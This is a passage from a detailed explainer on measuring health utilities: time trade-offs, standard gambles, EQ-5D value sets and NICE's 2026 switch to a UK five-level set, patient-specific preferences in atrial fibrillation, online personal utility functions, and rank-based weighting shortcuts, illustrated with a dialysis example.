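In the previous section, accepting six healthy years in exchange for ten on dialysis gave a utility of 0.6, which is six divided by ten. A respondent who would give up no time gives a health state a utility of 1, even if she dislikes it. Some people refuse to trade, perhaps because they have children to raise or because they object to choosing an earlier death.

A respondent who thinks a state is worse than dead has no answer to give, since even zero years in full health would be better than ten years in the state. The composite time trade-off deals with this by adding ten healthy years in front. She now compares ten years in full health followed by ten in the bad state with x years in full health alone. Setting the two equal gives 10 + (10 × utility) = x, so:

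utility = (x − 10) ÷ 10

If she would accept four healthy years rather than go through all twenty, the utility is −0.60. Giving up all ten healthy years yields −1, the lowest value possible in this task.

British researchers handled these states differently in the 1990s. Their respondents compared immediate death with ten years of life that began in the bad state and ended with enough healthy years to make up for it. If six bad years followed by four healthy ones are exactly as good as death, then (6 × utility) + 4 = 0, and the utility is −0.67. With one bad year and nine healthy ones, the utility is −9. A few answers like that would dominate any average, so the researchers replaced each negative value with minus the number of healthy years divided by ten, which turns −0.67 into −0.40 and −9 into −0.90. This limits the effect of extreme answers on the average, but the new values no longer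 follow from the trades that people made.

### Choosing between descriptions

In a discrete choice task, the respondent reads two health states and says which is better. She never has to find a point of indifference. In return, each answer carries much less information, and researchers need a statistical model to turn many choices into distances. The usual one is a logit model, which gives each state a value V and assumes:

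share who prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(V of A − V of B)))

If 75% of respondents prefer state A to state B, the gap between the two states' values is ln(0.75 ÷ 0.25) = 1.10. The unit is arbitrary because no respondent has compared either state with death or traded any years of life.

One solution is to anchor the scale with the time trade-off. Suppose the choices put the worst state 8 units below full health, and the time trade-off puts it at −0.60. Eight units then correspond to 1.60 of utility, so a gap of 1.10 units corresponds to 0.22. A hybrid model does this for all the answers at once. Devlin, Shah and colleagues used one to build an EQ-5D-5L value set for England from 996 people, each of whom completed ten time trade-offs and seven discrete choices (*Valuing health‐related quality of life*, 2017).

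### Why the tasks disagree

The task an interviewer uses affects the utility a person gives to a state. Standard gambles tend to give the highest utilities and rating scales the lowest, with time trade-offs often in between. Either people don't have a fixed value for each state, or some tasks don't measure it accurately.

The gap between ratings and trades is large enough that researchers with only ratings have often converted them with a formula fitted to answers from both kinds of task:

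utility = 1 − (1 − rating)^1.61

The conversion turns a rating of 0.50 into a utility of 0.67, and a rating of 0.30 into 0.44. The dialysis patient in the first section had a break-even point of 0.5625, so a rule that used her raw rating of 0.50 would advise against dialysis, while one that used the converted utility of 0.67 would advise in favour.

Risk aversion is the most obvious of several explanations economists have offered for the gap between gambles and trades. A patient might regard life on dialysis as 70% as good as full health and still refuse any operation with more than a 15% chance of killing her. Defenders of the standard gamble reply that her dislike of risk ought to count, since most medical decisions involve risk. Critics answer that the score then combines how bad dialysis is with how much she dislikes gambling, and that a rule may later apply it to a choice between two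 fairly certain futures. The two sides disagree about what the score is for, and further experiments on the tasks would not resolve that.

Many people care less about the distant future than about next year. This time preference affects the time trade-off because the years given up come at the end of life, so respondents give them up more readily and the state looks worse than they think it is. Loss aversion, the tendency to count a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, affects both tasks. A respondent who takes life in the impaired state as her starting point sees both death in the gamble and the lost years in the trade as losses, so she is reluctant to accept either.

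To see how large these effects could be, suppose a person's considered value for a state is 0.70. Time preference makes each year count 5% less to her than the year before, and loss aversion makes losses count twice as much as gains of the same size.

| What affects her answers | Standard gamble | Time trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Time preference | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Loss aversion | 0.82 | 0.82 |
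| Both | 0.82 | 0.78 |

In the gamble, moving to full health is a gain of 0.30 and dying is a loss of 0.70, which loss aversion doubles to 1.40. If p is the probability of full health, she is indifferent when p × 0.30 = (1 − p) × 1.40, which gives p = 0.82. Time preference doesn't affect the gamble because it shrinks the value of all the ten-year outcomes by the same proportion.

The economist Han Bleichrodt argued in 2002 that the known biases mostly raise standard gamble scores, while those in the time trade-off work in both directions and partly cancel out. This is a reasonable argument for using the time trade-off to estimate an average, but a weaker one for using it with a single patient, whose time preference and loss aversion may differ too much in size to cancel out.

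### From 102 states to 3,125

There are 3,125 states, too many for one respondent to value, and surveys cover only some of them. In *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues (2026) had members of the public value 102 states, about 3%, using the composite time trade-off. They interviewed 1,200 adults in England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland, 1,102 by video and 98 in person. According to the summary that accompanies *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), the interviews took place between January and September 2023 and each person valued ten states. That makes 12,000 valuations, or about 118 per state on average, before Rowen and colleagues removed the answers that respondents said they would reconsider.

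The resulting set works by subtraction. Each of the five questions has four levels below "no problems", and each of those levels has its own deduction, so there are twenty deductions in all:

utility = 1 − (deductions for mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety)

The score for the dialysis patient's profile, 21323, drops by one amount for slight mobility problems, by another for moderate problems with usual activities, and so on. In the worst state, 55555, the deductions total 1.567, so the utility is 1 − 1.567 = −0.567.

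An example with invented figures shows how the model estimates values for states that nobody valued. Suppose respondents on average value slight mobility problems alone at 0.95 and slight pain alone at 0.93. Deductions of 0.05 and 0.07 fit these answers exactly and predict 0.88 for a person with both problems. If respondents also valued the combination, at 0.86, no two deductions would fit all three answers exactly, so the model would use the pair that fits best. The real calculation finds the twenty deductions that best fit all the answers, then applies them to the other 3,023 states.

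Rowen and colleagues used a random-effects Tobit model, which they chose from several candidates using criteria set beforehand. Some people trade years away readily and others hardly at all, so one person's ten answers tend to be high or low together. The random effect accounts for this by shifting all of a respondent's answers up or down. The Tobit part accounts for the lower limit of the composite task by treating an answer of −1 as "−1 or lower", because a respondent who gave up all ten healthy years might have given up more if she could. The published value set keeps only the deductions and drops the personal shifts, which is appropriate for an average but removes the differences between people's values.

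Adding up the deductions also assumes that problems don't interact. *Transition-Level Utility Implications of the 2026 UK EQ-5D-5L Value Set* counts 12,500 ways in which one answer can get worse by one level while the other four stay the same. With twenty deductions, these changes have at most twenty different sizes. Going from slight to moderate pain lowers the score by the same amount whether the patient is otherwise well or bedridden. This is a strong assumption, but estimating a separate effect for every combination would require valuing far more than 102 states.

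The interviews met the study's quality standards, and an independent team checked the data at five points. According to the published summary, one limitation is that no single model can capture every feature of the time trade-off answers. A different reasonable model would give somewhat different deductions.

### Scoring a state by hand

The older questionnaire, the EQ-5D-3L, is a convenient example because its value set has only a dozen coefficients. Its three levels are no problems, some problems and extreme problems. The health economist Paul Dolan published the British value set in 1997, based on interviews from 1993.

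On this form, the dialysis patient would report some problems with everything except self-care, which gives the profile 21222.

| Item | Answer | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Any problem at all | Yes | 0.081 |
| Mobility | Some problems | 0.069 |
| Self-care | No problems | 0 |
| Usual activities | Some problems | 0.036 |
| Pain or discomfort | Some problems | 0.123 |
| Anxiety or depression | Some problems | 0.071 |
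| Total | | 0.380 |

Her utility is 1 − 0.380 = 0.620. Four years on dialysis would then be worth 2.48 QALYs, more than the 2.25 she would have without it.

If her pain becomes extreme and nothing else changes, the deduction for pain rises from 0.123 to 0.386. The older set also makes a single further deduction of 0.269 from any state with one or more extreme problems. Her utility falls by 0.532 to 0.088, and about half of that drop comes from the extra deduction. Four years on dialysis are then worth 0.35 QALYs.

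Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) report in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* that the penalty applies to 211 of the 243 possible states, and that 210 of those 211 have utilities below 0.5. No state has a utility between 0.883 and 1, so even the mildest recorded problem lowers a patient's utility by at least 0.117.

### What changed between the two sets

Scores range from 1 down to −0.567 in the 2026 set and −0.594 in the 1990s set, but the two sets differ a good deal within that range. Biz and colleagues give the average utility across all health states as 0.137 in the old set and 0.322 in the new one. These averages count every state equally, although some states are far more common among patients than others. Patients' scores also rise when researchers convert them to the new set. The worst scores rise most, so the difference between the scores for a bad state and a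 good one usually shrinks.

The relative weights of the five questions have changed too. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, reports that anxiety and usual activities now count for relatively more, and mobility and self-care for relatively less. Pain still counts most. Partly because of these changes, the two sets sometimes rank the same pair of states in opposite orders. Biz and colleagues compared each three-level state with the five-level state that has matching answers and found many such reversals. A treatment that moves a patient from one state to another can therefore count as an improvement under one set and a deterioration under the other.

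*The EQ-5D-5L*, NICE's public explanation of the change, reports that people are now less willing to give up years of life to avoid poor health. NICE adds that the questionnaire, interview methods and statistical modelling have also changed. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from public opinion. To find out, researchers would need to change one of these things at a time, for instance by asking today's public to value the old three-level states using the old interview.

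The method used to produce a set of values probably has a large effect on the scores. Devlin and colleagues' set for England used the same five-level questionnaire as the 2026 set, but its worst state had a utility of −0.285, about 0.28 higher than the worst state in the 2026 set. Only 5.1% of its states were worse than dead, compared with over a third in the three-level set. The English and UK populations are too similar for geography to explain a gap that large, so differences in the tasks, the model and the quality of the interviews are more likely causes.

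*The EQ-5D-5L valuation study for Trinidad and Tobago* interviewed 1,079 adults and combined their time trade-offs and discrete choices in one model. It compared the resulting values with five-level values that an existing conversion method had derived from the country's older three-level set. Although the two sets were strongly correlated (0.879), they differed by 0.157 on average. An error of that size in the utility of dialysis would amount to 0.63 QALYs over four years, about four times the gap between the two options in the invented example.

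The result also depends on which country's value set is used. *Choice and impact of EQ-5D-5L value set in cost-utility analyses* used different countries' value sets to score the answers from two multinational trials, including CONVINCE, which compared two forms of dialysis. The estimated gain in utility differed between the most and least favourable sets by an average of 0.008 in CONVINCE and 0.013 in the other trial. Different ways of filling in missing data changed the results by only 0.003 and 0.004.

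### The same 39 decisions, scored again

NICE judges a new treatment partly by its cost per QALY, which is the extra cost divided by the extra QALYs. Biz and colleagues obtained the economic models behind 39 NICE decisions published between 2016 and 2024. They converted the utilities in each model from the old set to the new one and left everything else, including survival and costs, unchanged.

The conversion relied on a survey in which 50,000 people filled in both versions of the questionnaire. The conversion therefore combines the change in how people answer the new form with the change in how the new value set scores their answers.

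| Treatments | Decisions | Median change in QALYs gained | Median change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other conditions, life extended | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other conditions, life not extended | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

All 17 cancer treatments gained QALYs, and all 11 treatments in the last group lost them. In the middle group, seven gained and four lost.

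The pattern arises because the new set compresses the scale. Suppose it raises the utility of a bad state from 0.50 to 0.65 and that of a better state from 0.70 to 0.78 (invented figures). A drug that adds two years in the better state now yields 1.56 QALYs instead of 1.40, a rise of 11%. A drug that moves patients from the bad state to the better one for ten years now yields 1.3 QALYs instead of 2.0, a fall of 35%, although neither drug's effectiveness has changed.

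The last group included treatments for migraine, ulcerative colitis, sleep apnoea, psoriasis and eczema. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reports that such treatments made up about a fifth of recent NICE appraisals, and cancer treatments over half. It also acknowledges that the change may disadvantage some disabled people, including those with multiple sclerosis or Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and says NICE will brief its committees about the groups affected.

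NICE still expects little effect on access to treatment, partly because the sample in the last group is small. Most of these treatments also produce very small QALY gains, which makes their cost per QALY very sensitive to price, so a modest discount could offset the change.

The second argument is right for some drugs but not all. Suppose a drug costs £10,000 and replaces a treatment that costs £9,000, so the extra cost is £1,000. If the QALY gain falls by 37%, the extra cost must also fall by 37% to restore the old cost per QALY. The manufacturer would have to cut the price by £370, which is less than 4%. If the existing treatment costs only £1,000, the cut would have to be £3,330, a third of the price. NICE bases its expectation on confidential commercial data, so outsiders can't check which case is more common.

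The new set also affects the extra weight NICE gives to treatments for severe conditions, because NICE measures severity by the QALYs patients stand to lose. This effect mattered less. In an analysis of 57 decisions, including the original 39, two treatments qualified for a lower weight than before.

### What NICE adopted, and when

NICE had already turned down one five-level value set, by Devlin and colleagues. In its *Position statement*, NICE told companies to convert five-level answers to the old three-level values instead. Independent reviewers had raised concerns about the quality of the set's interview data and the modelling. In the set's defence, NICE pointed out that the English study was one of the first of its kind and that the international protocol had since improved. *Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L with composite time trade-off for the German population* (Ludwig, Graf von der Schulenburg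 and Greiner, 2017) describes part of that work, a German trial of three changes to how interviewers run the composite task.

For several years, many patients in clinical trials filled in a five-level form, and analysts converted their answers into values from 1993. ISPOR describes this kind of conversion as inferior to valuing the five-level states directly.

NICE consulted on the new set from 15 April to 13 May 2026, according to its announcement. It proposed requiring the five-level values in its standard analyses for adults and having companies convert any three-level data to match. The new rules would apply only to evaluations that began after the change, and NICE would not reopen old recommendations just to rescore them.

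*EQ-5D population norms for England* reports that NICE adopted the change on 27 August 2026 through an interim methods statement, which takes precedence over its existing manuals. Alan Lamb of the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry gives the same date in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026). He also describes the association's own check of 71 appraisals, which found the same broad pattern as Biz and colleagues. The association warned that patients could lose access to some medicines. It has a financial interest in that warning because it represents companies that sell those medicines, but the direction of the effect it found agrees with the analysis that NICE commissioned.

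Old and new utilities will both be in use for some time. OHE notes that economic models often take the utilities for existing treatments from older studies that used the three-level form. A program that gathers utilities from published studies has to record which value set produced each one, because otherwise it could treat a change in scoring as a change in patients' health.

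## Measuring one person's own values instead of the average

NICE can use average values because it decides for everyone at once, but a doctor choosing a drug for one patient can't. Research on a common heart condition gives a good idea of how often the patient's own values would change the choice.

### Warfarin and the patient's own utilities

Atrial fibrillation is a heart rhythm disorder in which clots can form and cause strokes. Warfarin lowers the risk of stroke, but it can cause serious bleeding and requires regular blood tests. In *The impact of patients' preferences on the treatment of atrial fibrillation*, Protheroe, Fahey and colleagues (2000) interviewed patients aged 70 to 85 at eight general practices in Avon, in the west of England. They entered each patient's risks and utilities in a decision tree, which lists the possible outcomes of each treatment. For each treatment, they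 multiplied the utility of each outcome by its probability and added up the results. The treatment with the higher total best fits the patient's values.

Of 195 eligible patients, 97 took part. Protheroe and colleagues found that the analysis favoured warfarin for 59 of them (61%), considerably fewer than the guidelines recommended treating. Agreement with the guidelines was poor, with a kappa of 0.25 or less, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

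The patients' prescriptions matched their values only slightly more often than chance. Of the 59 patients whose analysis favoured warfarin, 28 had no prescription for it, while 17 of the other 38 did. (The paper's abstract describes those 38 as preferring warfarin too, which must be an error, since 59 and 38 make up all 97 patients.) Prescribing therefore matched the analysis for 52 of the 97 patients (54%). Randomly shuffling the same prescriptions among them would have produced a match for about 50%.

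Half the eligible patients did not take part, and the study did not test whether following the analysis would have made anyone better off. Protheroe and colleagues called for a randomised trial. *Cost effectiveness of preference based antithrombotic therapy* likewise noted that no trial had examined how using patients' preferences would affect their quality-adjusted survival.

Other studies have found the same. *Preference-based antithrombotic therapy in atrial fibrillation* (Man-Son-Hing, Gage and colleagues, 2005) reviewed eight studies with 890 patients. Some calculated the preferred treatment from utilities, as in Avon, and others told patients the risks and asked them to choose. With every method, the stroke risk at which patients began to prefer warfarin to aspirin varied a great deal. In six of the eight studies, fewer patients would have taken warfarin than the guidelines advised.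 At a stroke risk of 2% a year on aspirin, about two thirds of patients would prefer warfarin, so a rule that gave it to everyone at that risk would go against the wishes of up to a third.

Averages are particularly misleading here because a few patients dislike warfarin intensely. *How patients with atrial fibrillation value different health outcomes* (Robinson, Thomson and colleagues, 2001) used the standard gamble with 57 patients. Warfarin treatment managed by a family doctor had a median utility of 0.986 but a mean of 0.948. Severe stroke had a median of 0 and a mean of 0.189.

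The choice between median and mean can reverse the advice. Suppose that a patient expects to live ten years, and that warfarin lowers her chance of a severe stroke in that time by ten percentage points. A stroke would on average leave her disabled for the last five years. (These risks are invented, and the sum leaves out bleeding.)

| Utilities used | QALYs lost to taking warfarin | QALYs gained by avoiding stroke |
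|---|---|---|
| Median | 10 × 0.014 = 0.14 | 0.10 × 5 × 1.000 = 0.50 |
| Mean | 10 × 0.052 = 0.52 | 0.10 × 5 × 0.811 = 0.41 |

Warfarin comes out ahead when the median values are used, but behind when the means are used. The mean is still the right figure for policy, but it may describe very few patients. Robinson and colleagues recommended their values for decisions about groups and urged caution in using them for individuals.

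Many patients now take newer drugs that don't need regular blood tests, so the old percentages don't describe current choices. More recent work has surveyed preferences without calculating a recommendation for each patient. In *Patient preferences for stroke prevention treatments in atrial fibrillation in Asia*, Wang, Lu and colleagues found that patients in China, Taiwan and South Korea would accept a higher risk of non-disabling events to lower their risk of death or disability, but differed over how they wanted to take their treatment.

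### Building one person's value set

A decision tree for atrial fibrillation needs utilities for only a few outcomes, but the EQ-5D has 3,125 states, too many for one person to value individually. The surveys in the previous section asked each respondent to value about ten. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *A new method for valuing health* by asking people about the parts of a health state instead of the whole. Each person's answers combine into their own value set, called a personal utility function.

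Devlin and colleagues doubted that people have ready-made values for states they have never experienced. They thought respondents work out their values during the interview, so the interviewers encouraged discussion, showed respondents charts of their answers and let them change their minds.

We can illustrate the main steps with the dialysis patient, using the five-level EQ-5D and invented answers. She first rates the levels of severity on a scale from 100 for no problems to 0 for extreme problems. Suppose she rates slight problems 85, moderate problems 60 and severe problems 30. For her, slight problems are then 0.15 times as bad as extreme problems, moderate problems 0.40 times and severe problems 0.70 times.

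Next she weights the dimensions. She picks the one where going from extreme problems to none would matter most to her and gives that improvement 100 points. She then scores the same improvement in each of the other dimensions relative to that 100. This method, called swing weighting, makes clear how much pain or immobility she is comparing. Dividing each score by the sum of the scores gives weights that add up to 1.

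| Dimension | Points | Weight | Problems on dialysis | Share of full loss | Weight × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 80 | 0.20 | Slight | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Self-care | 80 | 0.20 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Usual activities | 100 | 0.25 | Moderate | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Pain or discomfort | 80 | 0.20 | Slight | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Anxiety or depression | 60 | 0.15 | Moderate | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Total | 400 | 1 | | | 0.22 |

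Life on dialysis therefore lowers her quality-of-life score by 0.22, on a scale where the worst state, 55555, lowers it by 1. Life without dialysis, with slight problems in her usual activities and slight anxiety, lowers it by 0.06.

This scale doesn't yet include death. To add it, she tells an interviewer or a program whether she would rather live in the worst state or be dead. If she would rather be dead, the program ranks all the states using her own answers and has her compare the middle one with being dead. It keeps halving the range until it finds a state that is about as bad to her as being dead. Suppose that state is 44444, severe problems on every dimension, which has a loss of 0.70. Dividing every loss by 0.70 gives that state a utility of 0.

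The full formula is:

utility = 1 − a × (w₁ × d₁ + w₂ × d₂ + … + w₅ × d₅)

Each w is the weight of a dimension, and each d is the share of that dimension's full loss at her level. The factor a stretches the scale so that death falls at 0. Here a is 1 ÷ 0.70, or 1.43, so dialysis has a utility of 0.69, life without it 0.91 and the worst state −0.43. She would get 2.74 QALYs from four years on dialysis and 2.29 from two and a half years without it.

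Suppose a second patient gives the same ratings and weights but considers moderate problems on every dimension (33333) as bad as being dead. Her a is 1 ÷ 0.40, or 2.5. The value of life on dialysis falls to 0.45 and that of life without it to 0.85. This gives 1.80 QALYs with dialysis and 2.13 without, so under the rule she is advised against dialysis. The two women rank health states in the same order and get opposite advice only because they place death at different points in that ranking.

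Devlin and colleagues tried a three-level version of these tasks with 76 people in the south of England, in interviews that lasted 25 to 90 minutes and averaged 46. Eighteen people (24%) never preferred death, even to the worst state, so the method could not anchor their scales. At the other extreme, one person's answers implied a utility of −31 for the worst state, and the researchers left that person out of the average.

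They also tested the assumption that problems don't interact. Respondents compared an improvement in one dimension when they had no other problems with the same improvement when they had moderate problems in other dimensions. Nearly three quarters preferred the improvement without other problems, though the additive formula values both equally. Some may have picked the option that ended in better health. If they didn't, the formula is wrong for most respondents.

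### From 46 minutes to seven

Few clinics could spend 46 minutes interviewing every patient this way. In *The Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) tool*, Schneider, van Hout and colleagues (2022) turned the interview into a web survey that people complete alone. Fifty people in the UK took an average of 7.2 minutes to complete it.

The tool is shorter partly because it asks about severity once instead of separately for each dimension. It assumes that if moderate pain is 40% as bad as extreme pain, moderate anxiety is also 40% as bad as extreme anxiety. Only 12 of the 76 people whom Devlin and colleagues interviewed had rated the middle level the same on all five dimensions, so this shortcut probably misrepresents many people. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether they struck the right balance between rigour and ease of use.

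Small features of the survey design affected the answers. An early version preset the three middle levels at 75, 50 and 25, and 26 of 50 people left the moderate level at 50. Another version asked people both to complete a time trade-off and to choose directly between the worst state and death, and 19 of 50 gave contradictory answers. Schneider and colleagues removed the presets and the time trade-off. People who prefer the worst state to death now mark its position on a line between death and full health, so everyone's scale has an anchor.

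To check the results, the researchers gave each person three choices between pairs of health states and used that person's utility function to predict the answers. They predicted 120 of 150 choices correctly (80%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Errors were more common when the two states had similar values. The error rate was 26% when the values differed by 0.1 and 10% when they differed by 0.3. In a larger UK survey of 874 people, Schneider, Devlin and colleagues correctly predicted 78% of the choices (*Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*, 2024).

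But these checks can't detect an error in where a person places death. The factor a multiplies both states' losses, so it never changes which one scores higher. In the dialysis example, the choice of treatment depended on this untested factor.

### How far people differ

In the pilot of 50 people, 23 ranked extreme pain or discomfort as the worst problem, 15 chose being unable to walk, eight being unable to wash and dress, and three extreme anxiety or depression. The utility of the worst state ranged from 0.7 to −3.2. With the dialysis patient's ratings and weights unchanged, the utility of dialysis is 0.93 if the worst state is set at 0.7 and 0.08 if it is set at −3.2.

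An average of such answers can fall where few people's answers lie. *Derivation of a South African tariff for the EQ-5D-5L* built a value set from about 60 people's functions. Asked about the worst state, 38% preferred being dead and 62% preferred the state or were indifferent. The state's average utility was −1.6, or 0.05 after the researchers raised every value below −1 to −1. There was a marked gap between the values of people who would rather be dead and those of people who would rather live, but 0.05 taken alone suggests that South Africans find the worst state about as bad as being dead.

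Separate value sets for men and women, or for old and young, would not solve this problem. In the survey of 874 people, Schneider and colleagues found that demographic characteristics explained only a small part of the differences in people's values. Either those values depend mostly on things the survey didn't record, or much of the measured difference is error. Researchers have to ask the same people again to find out which.

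### Nine dimensions and nearly two million states

The retest used a newer questionnaire, the EQ Health and Wellbeing Short (EQ-HWB-S). It covers nine dimensions, including exhaustion, loneliness and control over one's life, so the dialysis patient could now report her tiredness directly.

The questionnaire's developers started with 25 items. Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, explain that the developers cut the short form to ten items or fewer because they did not think the 25-item version could feasibly be valued with time trade-offs and discrete choices. Patients already fill in longer forms, such as the SF-36, but members of the public would have had to imagine and compare the states. Reducing the burden on the public limited what patients could report.

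Nine dimensions with five levels each give 5⁹ = 1,953,125 states and 36 deductions to estimate. Asking about levels and dimensions directly is attractive because the number of questions grows with the number of dimensions, not the number of states.

The approach looks workable for averages. *Using the OPUF approach to create a value set for the EQ-HWB-S* (Schneider, Ludwig and Marten, 2026) reports results from 658 people in Britain and Germany, with median completion times of 11 to 16 minutes. The estimates were about as precise as those of a conventional study of 520 people, although the two methods produced different dimension weights and different overall scales.

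### The same people two weeks later

Moolla and colleagues invited the 330 German respondents to take the survey again after two weeks and analysed 220 who had usable answers from both rounds. Most had diabetes or a rheumatic disease.

Only 42% ranked the same dimension as the worst both times. Moolla and colleagues also compared how each person's two functions ranked all the health states. The average correlation was 0.26, where 1 would mean an identical order. People were much more consistent when choosing between the worst state and being dead, with 83% giving the same answer.

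The position of death was far less stable when people had to mark it on a scale. Its intraclass correlation was 0.12, where 1 means everyone repeated their answer exactly and about 0 means two answers from one person were no more alike than answers from two different people. Leaving out people who gave several illogical answers probably made these results look better.

The group averages, by contrast, hardly changed. The average deduction was 0.08 in both rounds, and individual deductions changed by only 0.004 on average. Random errors cancel out in an average, so a method can produce a steady value set for a population even when it measures each member badly.

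The retest also casts doubt on the spread reported above. If the EQ-5D version has similar errors, much of the range from 0.7 to −3.2 comes from inconsistent answers rather than lasting differences in what people value. Inconsistent answers could also explain why age, sex and income predict so little.

A standard correction from psychological testing shows how much weight one unsteady answer deserves:

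best estimate = group average + reliability × (her answer − group average)

The German respondents rated the worst state at about −0.10 on average. If a patient from that group answers −0.90 and the reliability is 0.12, the best estimate for her is −0.10 + (0.12 × −0.80), or about −0.20, which is only about an eighth of the way from the average to her own answer. With a reliability of 0.80, the estimate would be −0.74.

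### What respondents thought they were answering

Some of the inconsistency probably comes from misunderstanding. In *How well do participants understand the questions asked*, Peasgood, Devlin and colleagues (2025) watched 27 people in the UK complete the EQ-HWB-S version while thinking aloud. Eighteen of them (67%) misunderstood at least one task so badly that their answers could not reflect their preferences.

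Fifteen people had such problems rating the levels, often because they read the scale backwards, and 13 had them when placing death on the scale. Three people put being dead at 100, which was labelled "no health or wellbeing problems", reasoning that the dead have no health problems. Others gave 100 because the option they preferred seemed 100% better than the alternative. A few, mostly older, answered about their own current health instead of the states described. Nobody had a major problem simply choosing between the worst state and being dead.

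Asking people whether they understood would not have caught all of this. One man called the survey "all really simple and intuitive" after struggling with the direction of a scale. Automatic checks can screen out a score of 100 for death or a repeatedly reversed scale, but not a plausible number given for the wrong reason. High reliability would not prove understanding either, because someone who misreads the scale the same way twice will give consistent answers. In the German retest, 23 people gave illogical level ratings in both rounds.

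### Whether one person's result can decide her care

Results from a single online session are not stable enough to base one person's treatment on. Moolla and colleagues could not tell whether the method, the nine-dimension questionnaire or the online format caused the inconsistency, so the evidence doesn't show that people lack stable values. They cite retests of the time trade-off that found an intraclass correlation of about 0.84, though they warn that the figures may not be directly comparable.

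Peasgood and colleagues recommend bringing interviewers back, which would restore much of the burden that the online tool removed. Interviews might well be worth that burden, but Devlin and colleagues interviewed each person only once, so their results can't show whether 46 minutes of discussion produces answers that last. The obvious next study is to repeat those interviews after two weeks.

The closer a decision is, the more stable a person's answers need to be. With the dialysis patient's ratings and weights, the advice changes only when she rates the worst state below about −1.05. If she rates it −0.2 one week and −0.7 two weeks later, the advice is dialysis both times. If she rates it −0.7 and then −1.4, the advice reverses, and a doctor should find out why her rating changed before using either number.

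Schneider and colleagues also suggest using the tool to aid discussion between patients and doctors. The number doesn't have to be as accurate for this use, because a patient who is dismayed to see that her answers favour dialysis can go back and change the answer that produced the result.

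## Asking fewer questions and what accuracy it costs

The online survey in the previous section cut a 46-minute interview to seven minutes, but its results were too unstable to guide one patient's care. A program can also ask for less information. It can have a patient rank her goals without saying how much each one matters, or ask only the questions whose answers could change the decision. If we make some assumptions about the patient, we can calculate how much accuracy each shortcut loses.

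### Ranking goals without weighing them

Edwards and Barron (1994), in *SMARTS and SMARTER*, presented two simple methods for scoring options against several goals. SMARTS uses swing weights, which the previous section described. SMARTER asks only for the order of the swings and gets the weights from a formula. If there are n goals, the goal in position k receives:

weight = (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n) ÷ n

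With three goals, the first gets a weight of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ÷ 3 = 0.611, the second 0.278 and the third 0.111. Decision analysts call these rank-order centroid weights because they lie at the centre of all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. They are the average of the three most extreme sets, which are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

The patient must rank the available improvements, because a goal's importance depends on how much the options differ on it. Length of life might come first if the options differ by 18 months and last if they differ by a week.

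Suppose the dialysis patient ranks length of life first, comfort second and time at home third. The two options have these invented scores:

| Goal | Dialysis | No dialysis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Comfort | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Time at home | 0.2 | 0.9 |

With centroid weights, dialysis scores (0.611 × 1.0) + (0.278 × 0.4) + (0.111 × 0.2) = 0.74 and no dialysis scores 0.60. But if her true weights are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, dialysis scores 0.59 and no dialysis scores 0.67. She would then get the wrong advice even though she ranked her goals correctly, because a ranking can't show that the three goals matter almost equally to her.

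If every set of weights that fits her ranking were equally likely, dialysis would be better under 84% of them. The formula would therefore pick the worse option for about one in six patients who gave this ranking and faced these options.

### Simulated weights and real ones

*Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (Barron and Barrett, 1996) tested three formulas of this kind. All three were surprisingly good at picking the best option, and the centroid formula was the most accurate.

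Simulations of this kind can favour the centroid formula by design. If a researcher draws the "true" weights evenly from all the sets that fit a ranking, the centroid is the average of those draws. Real people's weights may cluster elsewhere. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compared eight formulas with a large sample of weights that people had given. The centroid formula did relatively poorly. The sum reciprocal formula, which flattens the weights somewhat, came closest. A formula that makes each weight 0.716 times the one before it did just as well on three of the four measures of closeness.

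Applied to the dialysis patient, those two formulas give opposite advice:

| Source of the weights | Weights | Dialysis | No dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Sum reciprocal | 0.52, 0.30, 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Fixed ratio of 0.716 | 0.45, 0.32, 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| The patient | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

Asking for the weights themselves would fix this only if she could state them accurately. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (1998) simulated people whose stated weights contained random errors. Stated weights led to better choices than rankings when the errors were small or moderate, but not when they were large. Both methods led to much better choices than treating all goals as equally important. The paper concludes that asking for weights is usually worth the extra effort.

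A program can also check whether a particular patient needs to make that effort by scoring the options with each of the three extreme sets of weights. If one option wins all three times, it wins for every set of weights that fits the ranking, so more questions wouldn't change the choice. Dialysis wins with the first two sets but loses with equal weights, so the program should continue. A good next question is whether longer life matters at least twice as much to her as comfort. If she says yes, dialysis can't lose, whatever her exact weights are.

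### Choosing the next question

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) turned this idea into a general method. The program starts with a prior probability distribution over the utilities a new patient might have, which it can learn from earlier patients. It finds the option that is best on average, asks the question whose answer should improve the decision most, updates the distribution and repeats. It stops when the expected loss from acting on its current recommendation falls below a set limit.

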